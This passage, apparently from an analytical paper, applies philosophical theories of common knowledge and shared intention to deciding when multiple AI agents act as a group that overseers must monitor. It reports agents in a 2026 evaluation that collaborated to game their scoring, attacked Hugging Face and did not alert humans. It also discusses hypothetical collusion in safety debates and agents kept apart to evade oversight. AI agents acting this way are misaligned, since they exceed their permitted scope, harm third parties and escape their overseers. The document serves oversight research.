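*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with sufficiently high probability. An agent *p-believes* something if it gives it a probability of at least p. Roughly, a fact is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone does so, and so on. To establish this, it is enough to find an event that has happened and that, whenever it happens, leads everyone to p-believe both that it has happened and that the fact is true.

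C and D can do this with a single message. Suppose C tells D that the server is ready, the message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and no replies follow. If the message arrives, D knows that it has, and C assigns a probability of 0.9 to its having arrived. So when it arrives, it is common 0.9-belief that the server is ready. Since 0.9 is more than 2/3, C should switch, and D should switch if it receives the message. C's expected payoff from switching is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

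So C and D do better with one message than with Rubinstein's endless exchange, because the automatic replies give each agent a reason to worry when the next one doesn't come. After a long exchange they have many levels of knowledge, but for any p above 9/19, it is never common p-belief that the server is ready. Morris (1999) shows that there are different ways to replace knowledge with probability in the definition of common knowledge, that they produce very different notions, and that different purposes call for different notions.

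The value of p should depend on the stakes. If C would lose 99 instead of 2 by switching alone, it would need to be more than 99% sure that D would switch too. So there is no single degree of confidence that agents must have in one another before they can act together.

### Doubts about the infinite series

Lederman describes the generals explaining to their queen that they weren't ready to attack because they had exchanged only seventeen messages. He uses this scene to argue that the reasoning must be wrong somewhere, and he thinks the mistake is to assume that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. If the northern general thinks his colleague may be a fanatic who attacks regardless, he has a reason to attack. If he only thinks she suspects him of being a fanatic, he may still expect her to attack, and so on.

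The same reasoning applies to the electronic mail game. Suppose D has sent one message and believes there is a 60% chance that C is reckless, meaning that C switches as soon as it has sent one message. If C isn't reckless, it waits until it has sent two. D then puts the probability that C switches at 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19, or 15/19. This is above the 2/3 threshold, and D's expected payoff from switching is 7/19. Lederman also cites experiments in which people coordinated after only a few messages. An agent that knows its partner is a language model has even less reason to assume perfect rationality at every level.

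His other argument suggests that nobody ever has common knowledge. In Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), two game show contestants see a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall, and they win money if the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button. People's impressions of height vary a little, so for all the first contestant knows, the mast looks 3% shorter to the second. For all the second would then know, it looks 3% shorter again to the first. After 37 such steps, the height is 300 × 0.97³⁷, or about 97 cm. The contestants therefore lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though each can plainly see that it is.

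The philosopher Richmond Thomason treats this as a sceptical argument that needs a philosophical answer, not a technical one. The argument is weaker for two agents that read exactly the same characters in a file, although the problem of timing remains. It does not apply to a requirement of only three or four levels. If even people looking at the same boat cannot achieve the full series, a theory is probably wrong to require it for joint action.

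### Beliefs at the moment of acting

Friedenberg and Halpern drop a different assumption, that the members must hold their beliefs at the same time. In their main example, General Y finds an enemy she can't defeat alone, and she has to move on before General Z arrives at noon the next day. She lays traps along the enemy's line of retreat, as her training recommends, and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z. At 11:30 the next morning she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z, and she gives up hope. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks. The enemy retreats into the traps and loses.

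Y and Z seem to have defeated the enemy together, but they never had common belief about what they were doing. Z did not know an enemy was there until noon, and from 11:30 Y thought that Z would never come.

Y and Z had *action-stamped common belief*. Let Eᵃ(φ) mean that each member believes φ at every time when it is acting for the group's plan. The members have action-stamped common belief in φ if Eᵃ(φ), Eᵃ(Eᵃ(φ)) and so on, without end, are all true. When Y laid the traps, she believed that Z would attack. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had laid the traps and that she had believed, when laying them, that he would attack. It doesn't matter what either believed at other times.

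Friedenberg and Halpern prove that this is necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour in a particular sense. They do not define joint behaviour in general, but propose one property it should have, which is that whenever members act, they believe that all members do their parts whenever they are supposed to. This property excludes the case of two thieves, Jasper and Horace, who happen to rob the same bank on the same day. Each disables half of the security systems and gets away with the money, unaware that the remaining systems would have stopped him if the other thief hadn't disabled them.

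If χ is the content of the required belief, a system has the property in all possible situations exactly when χ is action-stamped common belief in all of them. Common belief implies the property because its first level, Eᵃ(χ), is the property itself. Conversely, if the property holds in every situation, then Eᵃ(χ) is true in every situation that an agent considers possible, so agents that act believe Eᵃ(χ) too. Eᵃ(Eᵃ(χ)) is therefore true in every situation, and repeating the step proves each higher level.

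The infinite series therefore follows if the first level holds in every possible run of the system. If Z thought that Y might have laid traps without expecting anyone to come, the second level would fail. The log of a single run isn't enough to establish that the first level holds in every run.

The condition also deals with delay better than with loss. If Y's soldier had a 10% chance of never finding Z, Y couldn't simply believe that Z would do his part, and the condition would have to include probabilities again. When agents must act simultaneously, the condition amounts to ordinary common belief, so it doesn't help C and D if they have to switch at the same instant. It does help if D can wait until it sees that C has switched.

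For example, rescuers enter a collapsed building and prop up the roof so that a robot can remove it, although this makes it more dangerous for them to leave on their own. They expect the robot in two or three hours, but it takes eight, and by then they may have stopped believing that it will come. A robot that required common belief would refuse to start, and everyone would have to wait a week for a heavier machine. It could begin immediately if it only had to consider what the rescuers believed when they propped up the roof.

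The account also allows the membership to change. Firefighters start work at a fire before they know which colleagues will join them, and some leave before others arrive. Friedenberg and Halpern represent such a group by a description, such as "the firefighters at the scene", which picks out different people at different times. The condition applies to each person who acts while in the group. A membership belief can then take the form "whoever is on duty will do this".

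### Is there any good reason for the condition?

Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, argues that philosophers who build joint action out of individual intentions, as Bratman does, have usually assumed that it requires common knowledge without arguing for this. He holds that common knowledge is not needed to make the participants jointly responsible or to ensure that each treats the others as partners and not as tools, though some might think it serves these purposes. In *An Account of Boeschian Cooperative Behaviour* (Blomberg, 2015), he argues that either the common knowledge condition is unnecessary or the theory that relies on it fails to capture intentional joint action.

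One possible defence of requiring common knowledge is that I can plan around your intentions only if I know what they are. This is a reason to require that I know your intentions, and perhaps that you know mine, but not to require a fifth or fiftieth level of knowing what the other knows.

According to Friedenberg and Halpern, Blomberg's counterexample involves an agent that wrongly thinks the others don't share its intention, but thinks that what they do intend will lead them to act helpfully anyway. For example, A might intend that the two translators produce the whole manual while believing that B only wants to try out a new glossary on chapters 7 to 12. In fact, B also intends that they produce the whole manual. The manual gets translated, and each does its part expecting the other to do its part too.

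Bratman could fairly object that the example doesn't fit his own theory, because A can't intend the manual to get done partly through an intention that it thinks B lacks. But Friedenberg and Halpern find Blomberg's argument compelling, and it is compatible with their theorems, which concern beliefs about what the other members do, not why they do it.

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill went further in his 2012 paper "Joint Action and Development". He focused on young children, who seem to do things together before they can think about other people's thoughts in any sophisticated way. If joint action helps them develop this ability, it can't require the ability from the start. Butterfill argues that a simple kind of joint action requires only a *shared goal*, which means that each agent's actions aim at the same outcome, each expects the others to act towards it too, and each expects the outcome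 to result from what they all do.

The two translators easily meet these conditions, but so would some agents that hide from each other. Suppose two rival companies each run an agent that secretly corrects the same public web page. Each agent has noticed the other's corrections, expects more of them, and expects the page to become accurate through their combined work. Bratman would exclude them because their intentions aren't out in the open. But if the concern is what agents can achieve in combination, secrecy does not obviously make them safer to ignore.

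### Short-lived agents, copies and agents in the dark

The membership of a group of software agents may change from minute to minute as the system starts new agents and stops those that have finished. An agent that runs from 14:03 to 14:09 can't learn who all the others are, and any list would soon be out of date. It can still believe that some agent will take each open task on the board, and that belief is enough under the version of the condition that covers changing groups. Requiring common knowledge of a fixed membership would exclude almost every large group of this kind, however well its members worked together.

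Copies of one model have a further advantage because they can share conventions from the beginning, without exchanging a message. People can have common knowledge by witnessing something together or by belonging to the same community, as all licensed drivers know what a red light means. Halpern and Moses point out that the equivalent of community membership in a computer system is information that the designers put into every processor before it starts. Copies can sometimes also predict one another by working out what they would do themselves.

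Suppose two copies lose contact and each must choose one of four servers to meet on, a version of the problem Liz and Robert face in the department store. If both receive the same text and follow the same fixed procedure, they will choose the same server. Language models often select words partly at random, so perfect agreement is unlikely. If the model picks the first server 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, two copies will meet with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52%, compared with 25% for agents that pick each server with equal probability. The tendency to choose alike is a disadvantage when the copies need to make different choices, as in Riedl's number game.

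Copies can agree in this way without believing that they belong to a group. A copy may choose the first server because it comes first in the list, without considering its partner. To test this, an investigator could tell the copy that its partner is a different model that usually picks the third server. If the copy still picks the first, its choice probably didn't depend on any belief about the partner.

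The formal definition of knowledge doesn't help draw this distinction. In the framework Halpern and Moses use, a processor knows whatever follows from the information available to it, even if it never works this out. Anything true in every run of the system is therefore common knowledge among all the processors. This definition makes it easier to prove what agents can't achieve, but under it, copies that have never considered one another would have a great deal of common knowledge.

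Some agents do not know that there is a group, such as the third agent that A and B hired to translate labels and the code reviewer with no sign that other reviewers exist. The requirements of common knowledge, action-stamped common belief and Butterfill's shared goal all exclude them from the joint action, because these agents expect nothing of the others.

An overseer who has collected everyone's logs may see a group even if no member does. One log may show who runs the website, another who runs the payment system, and a third when they will switch. Halpern and Moses call this *distributed knowledge*, which is what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows. It would be a mistake to assume that the members have this overview. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a related proposal by Roy and Schwenkenbecher that "pooled knowledge" is enough for shared intentions, because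 it would lead a rational member to step in as coordinator. If that is right, the overseer should look for an agent that has begun to coordinate the others.

An agent that coordinates a hundred workers could also deliberately tell each of them nothing about the others. The workers would not be parties to a joint action, but they could carry out the coordinator's plan just as well. If group-level oversight applied only to agents that knew of one another, a developer could avoid it by keeping its agents from learning about one another.

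### What an overseer can check

No finite record can show an infinite series of beliefs, and acknowledgements between members seldom establish more than two or three levels of it. An overseer can check the first level of the action-stamped condition much more easily, provided they examine each member's beliefs when that member acts.

Suppose one agent reads a plan for tidying a customer database. Under the plan, it must find the duplicate records, and whichever agent is on duty later must delete them. It posts its list at 14:05. At 14:10 it receives a mistaken notice that no other agent is coming, and it shuts down. A second agent starts at 14:20, reads the plan and the list, and deletes the duplicates at 14:22. An overseer who looked at the system at 14:15 would find no agents running and no shared beliefs. The relevant evidence is what each agent had in its input when it acted, at 14:05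 and 14:22.

The overseer could test whether the first agent relied on the plan by restarting it many times from its state just before 14:05, with the plan changed to say that nobody will delete the duplicates. If the agent usually stops compiling the list, its work depended on what it expected another agent to do.

It is easier to show that an agent did not believe it was part of a group than to show that it did. If the logs are complete, and nothing in the agent's instructions, training or reading gave it reason to think that other agents were involved, it almost certainly had no such belief. But an agent whose log mentions the others repeatedly might still have done the same thing alone.

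## Do the criteria keep out agents that merely react or fight?

The two agents fighting over a server know more about each other than most teammates do. If awareness of one another and quick responses were enough for acting together, these two would qualify. A useful criterion has to exclude them, along with the carts in the aisle and the forty sellers, without also excluding groups that an overseer ought to worry about.

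The table applies the five views to the four test cases. The views address different questions, so each row begins with its question.

| | Common trigger | Mutual adjustment | Open conflict | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interlocking intentions:** do they act jointly? | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Group's standpoint:** do they act jointly? | No | No | No | Probably |
| **Organised group:** are they a collective agent? | No | No | No | If the plan binds them |
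| **Best predicted as one:** are they a collective agent? | Not if their sales move the price | Not while they keep dodging | Depends on the tests | Probably |
| **Harmful interaction:** should someone oversee them together? | If the market suffers | If the jam does harm | If others need the server | Not yet |

Criteria that require shared intentions, a group standpoint or an organisation exclude the forty sellers, because none of the sellers takes the others into account. A criterion based on prediction excludes them less reliably. When agents' choices don't affect one another, those that each maximise their own return also maximise the total, so a model of one big trader would predict forty strangers perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a proposition about fixed members that can exclude the sellers if their selling rules are fixed, but it doesn't apply to agents that revise their rules.

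The one-trader model fails if the sales move the price. Suppose each agent sells one lot, and the price per lot is $100 minus 50 cents for every lot sold in the same minute. Forty lots sold at once bring in $80 each, or $3,200 in total. If the price recovers after a minute, a single owner would sell twenty lots, wait, and sell the other twenty, for $3,600. The agents all sold at 10:02, so they did not behave like a single owner.

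The verdicts in the team's column nearly agree, but some of them are also doubtful. When one agent takes over part of the testing, that is good evidence that it intends the whole move to succeed, but it could be acting for its own reasons and not as one of "us". The four count as an organised group only if their plan settles disagreements between them. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, gives a reason not to call a group an agent even when its members clearly act together. He thinks anything with intentions needs a fairly rich and coherent set of other attitudes, and people who act together often share only a few.

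### An equilibrium that looks like a shared intention

Gold and Sugden argue that the usual accounts of collective intention have trouble excluding agents that merely react to each other. Their main example is a game called Hawk-Dove. Suppose two agents, K and L, both want the same block of processor time. Each can offer to share it and back down if the other insists, or claim all of it and refuse to give way. If both claim it, their jobs crash. The payoffs, with K's first, are:

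| | L: share | L: claim |
|---|---|---|
| **K: share** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **K: claim** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

On this platform, the agent that started earlier almost always claims the block and the later one almost always offers to share, and this is common knowledge. K started earlier. It expects L to share, so it claims the block and gets 3 instead of 2. L expects K to claim, so it offers to share and gets 0 instead of −5. The two choices therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

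K and L could meet Bratman's central conditions. Suppose K intends the outcome in which K claims the block and L gives way. K also believes that this will happen partly because L intends to do its part, and that L intends this partly because it expects K to claim. L has the corresponding intention and beliefs. Their plans mesh, since both can be carried out, and all of this is common knowledge. On this reading, K and L share an intention that K take everything, although L is only avoiding a crash.

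The problem remains even though Bratman was writing about plans that unfold over time. If K and L met every day, "K always claims and L always gives way" would be a long plan with daily subplans that mesh. Gold and Sugden recognise that Bratman has further requirements, such as a willingness to help and responsiveness during the action, but they complain that he states these informally and relies on readers to know already what cooperation is.

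Gold and Sugden make a similar complaint about Searle. One could say that K has the intention "we carry out this pair of choices by means of my claiming the block". Searle would presumably answer that K and L are not cooperating, but he does not analyse cooperation. Tuomela and Miller require each member to act so that the participants succeed in their joint action. This may exclude two fishers who each overfish because it is in their interest whatever the other does, but Gold and Sugden find it unclear how it would exclude K and L.

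Their own solution is to examine how the agents reached their intentions. K reasons that claiming will almost certainly bring it 3, that sharing will bring it 2, and that it prefers 3. The pair plays no role in this reasoning, so K's intention is not collective. If K and L had reasoned as a team aiming for the highest average payoff, both would have chosen to share, because the average would then be 2 instead of 1.5.

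### The stranger on Fifth Avenue

Bratman agrees that equilibrium and common knowledge are not enough. In his example, you and I are walking together down Fifth Avenue, and a stranger is walking alongside us. All three of us keep roughly the same pace without bumping into each other. You and the stranger may each be doing what suits you best given what the other does, and this may be common knowledge, but you are not walking together.

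Bratman distinguishes expecting something from intending it. Suppose I am socially awkward and expect to offend someone at a party. I don't have to work out how. If I intended to offend someone, I would need to find a way, and I would reject options that would prevent it, such as staying at home.

The stranger may even want to stop you from getting down the street, but see no way to do so without touching you. He expects you both to reach the corner and plans his own steps accordingly. But he doesn't intend that you both get there, and he wouldn't help if you stumbled. He might also prefer to push you along, as in the mafia case, but lack the strength. So he doesn't intend you to get there by way of your own intention, though he expects you to.

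Gold and Sugden anticipated that Bratman might find their reading of his conditions too glib. He replies that it equates intending with believing, and that this is "quite simply, false".

His reply works for K and L, but we have to consider each agent separately. Suppose K's claim gets lost on its way to the scheduler, and only L notices. If L intended K to have the whole block, it would have a reason to resend the claim. But L gets nothing when K takes the block and could get 2 or even 3 if K doesn't, so it will probably keep quiet. L expected K to win and adapted to this, but didn't intend it. K may well intend L to give way, and might threaten L to make sure it does, but the intention isn't shared because only K has it.

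The reply is less decisive when each agent benefits from what the other does. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want both cars to keep right. If one drifts towards the middle, the other flashes their lights. Each seems to intend that they get past each other, partly through the other's intention to do so, and each is willing to help. But each may have reasoned only about their own safety, in which case Gold and Sugden's test would exclude them.

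Bratman could accept that the drivers act together for a few seconds. He is willing to count people who meet by accident and walk together briefly, and people who spontaneously applaud an outstanding performance. This seems reasonable, but it could also cover software that sets prices. Suppose one seller's agent sees that a rival is about to cut its price because of a typing error. By warning the rival, the agent would help keep both prices high rather than just predict what the rival will do. The two agents may then satisfy Bratman's conditions without having exchanged a promise, whether or not a court would find an agreement.

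The carts in the aisle are an easier case. Each agent wants its own cart to reach the far end, and passing the other cart is only one way to get there. An investigator could offer one agent a button that switches the other cart off and rolls it into a side bay. If the agent uses the button as readily as it would steer around the other cart, it doesn't intend that they both get through. If the agents instead start sending messages such as "I'll take the left", and each waits for the other to confirm, they have begun a small joint action.

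### Fights, matches and games

Two agents in open conflict meet several of the conditions for joint action. Each agent's choices depend on the other's, each responds to the other's moves within seconds, and it is common knowledge who is fighting whom and why. If a definition required only these conditions, the two agents would count as acting jointly.

Bratman avoids this by requiring the participants' responses to track a joint action that they intend. He contrasts this with two soldiers fighting to the death, who respond closely to each other but aren't trying to do anything together. The two agents on the server also lack a joint aim. It would be odd to say that each intends that "we fight", since each could reach its goal more easily if the other disappeared. Their plans don't mesh either, because only one of them can have sole control.

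The other accounts exclude the fight for different reasons. Gilbert would find no joint commitment, since neither agent would have grounds to complain if the other gave up. Tuomela requires members to succeed or fail together, whereas each of these agents succeeds only if the other fails. List and Pettit would look for a way of forming joint judgments, and the agents have none. In each case, the agents are excluded because they lack an aim, a commitment or a procedure, so evidence about how closely they watch each other won't settle whether they count as a collective agent.

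Some fights are joint actions. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle contrasts a prizefight with an assault in an alley. Two boxers have to cooperate to hold a fight before either can try to knock the other down. They turn up at the same place, wear gloves, and stop when the bell rings. A man who creeps up behind another and hits him has no such arrangement with his victim, even if the victim hits back.

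Chess has the same two levels. Each player intends that the two of them play a game, and relies on the other's intention to play. Their plans for the clock, the order of moves and the recording of the result mesh, but their plans for winning can't both succeed. Bratman's condition would exclude chess if it applied to every plan the players have. He sets competitive activities aside in the 2008 paper. The natural solution is to require plans to mesh only for the activity under a given description, so that the players act jointly in playing a game of chess but not in White's attempt to win.

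The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a football team executing a pass play among its examples of shared activity. The defenders share in the match but not in the pass play, even though they respond to its every step and may determine how it ends. Whether all the players on the field are acting together therefore depends on whether the question is about the match or the pass.

A company could have one agent attack a server and another defend it as a security exercise, with both agreeing to stop at six o'clock and leave the backups alone. Until six, their log might match that of the open conflict move for move. To tell them apart, an investigator could cut off one agent's connection for a minute. In the exercise, the other agent would have a reason to wait or report the fault, just as a chess player might stop the clock if the opponent fell ill, while in a real fight it would take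 the server.

The investigator could also expose the backups to the attacking agent when attacking them would help it win. If the agent leaves them alone, that suggests it is keeping to an agreement that limits the contest. If attacking them wouldn't help, the test is uninformative, because an agent with no such agreement might also leave them alone.

Two agents may also appear to compete while following a private agreement about which of them will lose. AI systems that collude in a safety debate would be one example. An overseer who assumed that conflict rules out joint action would miss this kind of collusion.

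### Telling a duel from a duet

Two singers who keep adjusting to each other and two fencers both have a strong joint structure, meaning that the pair's behavior predicts the next moment much better than each person's behavior alone. Measures of synergy such as Riedl's can detect this structure, but they aren't designed to measure whether the two people have the same goal.

Jørgensen and colleagues' definition is more likely to exclude such agents, since it requires a utility function that makes the pair's behaviour rational. It isn't enough for the two agents to care about the same thing. In an example the paper uses for a different purpose, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible.

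For some fights, one can prove that no common utility explains every move. Suppose the attacker on the server chooses port 1 or port 2, and the defender chooses one of them to guard. The defender wants the choices to match, and the attacker wants them to differ. They go through the following steps:

1. Both choose port 1. The attacker gains by switching to port 2.
2. The defender gains by switching to port 2 as well.
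3. The attacker gains by switching back to port 1.
4. The defender gains by switching back to port 1, and they are where they started.

If the pair had a common utility U that increased with each of these moves, U would be higher at the end than at the beginning. But the beginning and the end are the same situation, so no such U exists. A common utility does explain everything done by two singers who want to sing the same note. It is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. If one is high and the other low, either of them can increase the utility by switching, and then neither has a reason to move again.

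This test doesn't exclude conflicts that settle down, and many do. K and L stop changing their choices once K claims the block and L gives way. They even behave as though they were maximising a single number, which is 0 if both share, 1 if exactly one claims the block, and −4 if both claim it. When K switches from sharing to claiming while L shares, K gains 1 and the number rises by 1. If L then claims the block too, L loses 5 and the number falls by 5. Game theorists call a function that tracks every agent's individual gains in this way a *potential*.

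K and L could therefore pass for a collective agent with an odd goal. Neither cares about this number, and by this measure sharing ranks below an outcome that leaves them worse off in total. Someone who holds the fourth view could accept this and say that a goal is whatever predicts behaviour. But an overseer who wants to find agents that will help each other needs a narrower definition of a goal.

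One solution is to require a common utility that gives weight to each member's payoff, and then change the payoffs. Suppose the platform raises the reward for sharing from 2 to 2.9 each. The pair would get 5.8 by sharing and 3 if K takes everything. A pair that cared equally about both members' payoffs would share, as it would have before. K still claims the block, because 3 is more than 2.9. The potential correctly predicts K's choice, but no goal that counts K's and L's payoffs equally does.

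Jørgensen and colleagues work through a game in an appendix that involves both conflict and cooperation. Two players choose between opera and football. If both choose opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose football, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Both choosing opera is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing football. In a third equilibrium, each independently chooses its own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then make the same choice only 4 times in 9, and each gets 2/3 on average, which is less than the 1 a player gets when both choose the other's favourite. A single agent maximising their total payoff could choose either of the first two equilibria but would never choose the third.

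Another test is to change one agent's goal and see what the others do. An investigator could tell one of the four agents on the team that the company has cancelled the new system. That agent should tell the others, and all four should stop. If the investigator tells one of the fighting agents that it no longer needs the server, it will stop fighting, but the other will take control. The second agent's behaviour changes because it has lost its opponent, while its goal remains the same. The test would also expose a staged fight if a private message to one agent led both to change their supposedly opposed plans.

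### Infiltrators and coerced members

Suppose the agent that tests the records for the team secretly works for a rival company. It does the testing well, because poor work would attract attention, and it sends the rival a copy of every record it tests. The other three agents think of it as a colleague.

Bratman requires the participants to be open with one another and to intend that their plans mesh. Someone fails these conditions if they intend that the two of us go to New York but plan to trick me into taking the train when I intend to drive. The infiltrator's deception is more serious than that, so on a strict reading the four agents don't share an intention to move the records. It isn't obvious that the three honest agents share one either, since each intends that all four do it. An overseer who used these conditions as a filter would overlook the whole group because one member was lying,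 even though the records still get moved.

Gold and Sugden describe a type of team reasoning that handles this better, which Bacharach called *restricted*. It allows that some members of a group may not identify with it. The members who do identify with it choose what is best for the group, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. The philosopher Donald Regan proposed a moral theory with the same structure, in which each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results. The three honest agents can then be a team even though a fourth agent in the group is not part of it.

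This reasoning assumes that the honest agents know which of them are honest. Until they discover the infiltrator, they have to work with probabilities. If an honest agent gives each of its three colleagues an independent 90% chance of being honest, the chance that all three are honest is about 73%. That might be enough for moving old invoices but not for handling passwords.

Gilbert's account has the advantage of including the infiltrator. The parties create a joint commitment when they all openly express their readiness, whatever they privately intend. The infiltrator told the others it would help, so they can accuse it of betrayal, which makes sense only if there was a commitment to break. An organised group can also include an infiltrator that does its job. Both criteria are better guides for an overseer deciding which agents to halt, since stopping only the three honest agents would leave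 the dangerous one running.

A coerced member raises a different problem. Suppose one agent threatens to shut down another unless the second helps it copy some files. The second agent works out which files to copy, warns the first about a full disk, and changes its schedule to fit. Bratman thinks that two people can act together even if one coerces the other. The threat explains why the second agent intends that they copy the files, but that intention still guides its planning and actions, whereas in the mafia case the victim's intentions play no role.

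Bratman argues against Gilbert using a case of coercion, in which a master insists that a slave working with him has an obligation not to stop without permission. Bratman regards the master's claim as a bluff. Gilbert can reply that the obligations of joint commitment aren't moral obligations and can exist even when it would be wrong to enforce them. Team reasoning rules out coerced agents more clearly, because a threatened agent asks what will happen to *it* if it refuses, and so isn't reasoning as a member of a team.

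The pair is as capable as two volunteers would be, so a criterion that excluded it would be dangerous for an overseer to use. But the coercion affects the remedy, because the second agent may stop by itself if someone removes the first agent's power to carry out its threat, while a willing partner would probably continue.

### Workers who don't care about the plan

In large organisations, many people help carry out a plan without caring whether it succeeds. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro discusses such *alienated* participants in his 2014 essay "Massively Shared Agency". A clerk may process forms for the salary and not care what the ministry does with them. Bratman's conditions don't fit the clerk, who intends to process the forms but doesn't intend that "we" achieve the ministry's aims. Shapiro argues that members can act together by accepting a plan that someone designed for them.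 They can accept it by doing their own parts and letting others do theirs.

This is less of an objection to Bratman than to anyone who applies his conditions to a large swarm, because his 2008 paper is about small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. He includes two people singing a duet or walking together, but not an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. A thousand agents that take orders from an orchestrator are much more like the orchestra, so their failure to meet his conditions is little evidence that they are harmless or unconnected.

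Suppose an orchestrator sends each of a thousand agents a short task, and together the tasks make up a search for weak passwords across a company's network. Every agent knows that there is a larger plan and that others are working on it. None cares whether the plan succeeds, and none would help another that got stuck. Requiring each member to intend the joint result excludes these agents, and so does requiring members to help one another. Team reasoning excludes them unless they treat the orchestrator's goal as the group's. Gilbert's account could include them only if accepting a task from the orchestrator committed an agent to the others.

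The conditions that best exclude opponents therefore also miss indifferent workers, because neither the two fighting agents nor the thousand searchers intend to achieve anything together. If an overseer dropped the requirement of a shared aim to include the searchers, a condition based only on interdependence and common knowledge would also count the two fighting agents as a collective agent.

Shapiro's idea of a plan that members merely accept can distinguish the searchers from the fighting agents. The searchers' tasks come from one plan, while each of the fighting agents has its own plan for defeating the other. An overseer can check whether the searchers' plan directs them by changing the orchestrator's goal from finding weak passwords to finding outdated software. If the thousand agents soon receive different tasks and carry them out, the plan is directing them even though none of them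 cares about it. The two fighting agents have no common plan that anyone could change in this way, unless someone has arranged their fight as an exercise.

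## The Hugging Face incident as a test of the criteria

Unlike the thousand searchers, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no orchestrator, because OpenAI meant each of them to work alone. Most of the evidence on how they organised themselves comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

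OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, each with its own task. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of the test programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that the agents all fetched software from the same internal store, and that it could leave messages there. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

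By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack that breached parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agent that started the board, here called the founder, named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a larger budget arrived. This second agent, here called the coordinator, named itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI withheld the end of the name). The coordinator sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.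 Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

### Did the agents believe they were a group?

Many agents chose names and mostly kept to them, so that others could reply. One agent addressed a question about a technical fault to "COLLECTIVE". Agents with the same task looked for one another, called themselves "exact duplicates" and formed teams. An agent that had just found the board reasoned, "We've found other agents!"

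The agents that used the board mostly had loose beliefs about membership, in which the members were whoever was on the board. One agent supposed that there might be hundreds of others working in parallel, some on its own task. As far as anyone knows, the tens of thousands of agents from the same evaluation that never used the board had no such beliefs about it.

Talk of a collective proves little by itself, but some agents also treated the board as an authority. When they came across something alarming, such as an exposed private key, they reported it to the board. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

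### What the board made public

Any agent that found the board could read it, but the board was too large for anyone to read in full. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries alone came to 14 megabytes. An agent that posted a message therefore knew that others could see it, but not who had seen it.

Some agents missed things that were in plain view. The founder did not know that other agents had set up a smaller board five hours earlier. It also thought the others had discovered messaging independently, when its own message had probably inspired them. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but no one ever posted there. Five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, also invented mailboxes, and this time the idea spread.

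Agents often understood very terse messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

The most important belief on the board was that the evaluation would reject answers the agents had obtained by unintended means. The agents passed this on to newcomers, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, it was false, because OpenAI had no such check. The agents thus had at best a common belief, not common knowledge, and much of their cooperation depended on it. They had found a way to produce the answers within hours, so if one of them had learned the truth and convinced the rest, most of their joint projects would have lost their purpose.

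### One aim or hundreds of similar ones?

The agents with impossible tasks all wanted a general way to get a passing score. To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scoring, or access to it** | 97 |
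| **A solution to a task, or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **Infrastructure or credentials to share** | 66 |
| **Exploring an opportunity** | 44 |
| **An assignment or division of labour** | 25 |
| **Resetting the program they had to exploit** | 25 |
| **Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour** | 21 |

Even if 97 agents have the same reason to act, they may not share an aim, just as the forty sellers all wanted to make money but were not pursuing anything together. But information about the scoring would help every agent once one of them posted it, so even an agent that cared only about its own task had a reason to join in. A solution to a particular task would help only the agents with that task.

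The difference in emphasis between the two main accounts therefore matters. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring. On OpenAI's description, the attack looks more like many agents using the same opening for their own purposes. The table can't settle the matter, because most agents had both reasons and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

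Better evidence comes from agents that volunteered for experiments that could end their own run. Suppose an agent has a chance c of passing its own task, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chance of each of n other agents by d. A team reasoner that counts every pass equally should volunteer if

nd > c.

If 300 agents would each gain one percentage point in their chance of passing, the expected benefit is three more passes, so a team reasoner should volunteer however good its own prospects are. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse whenever c is above zero.

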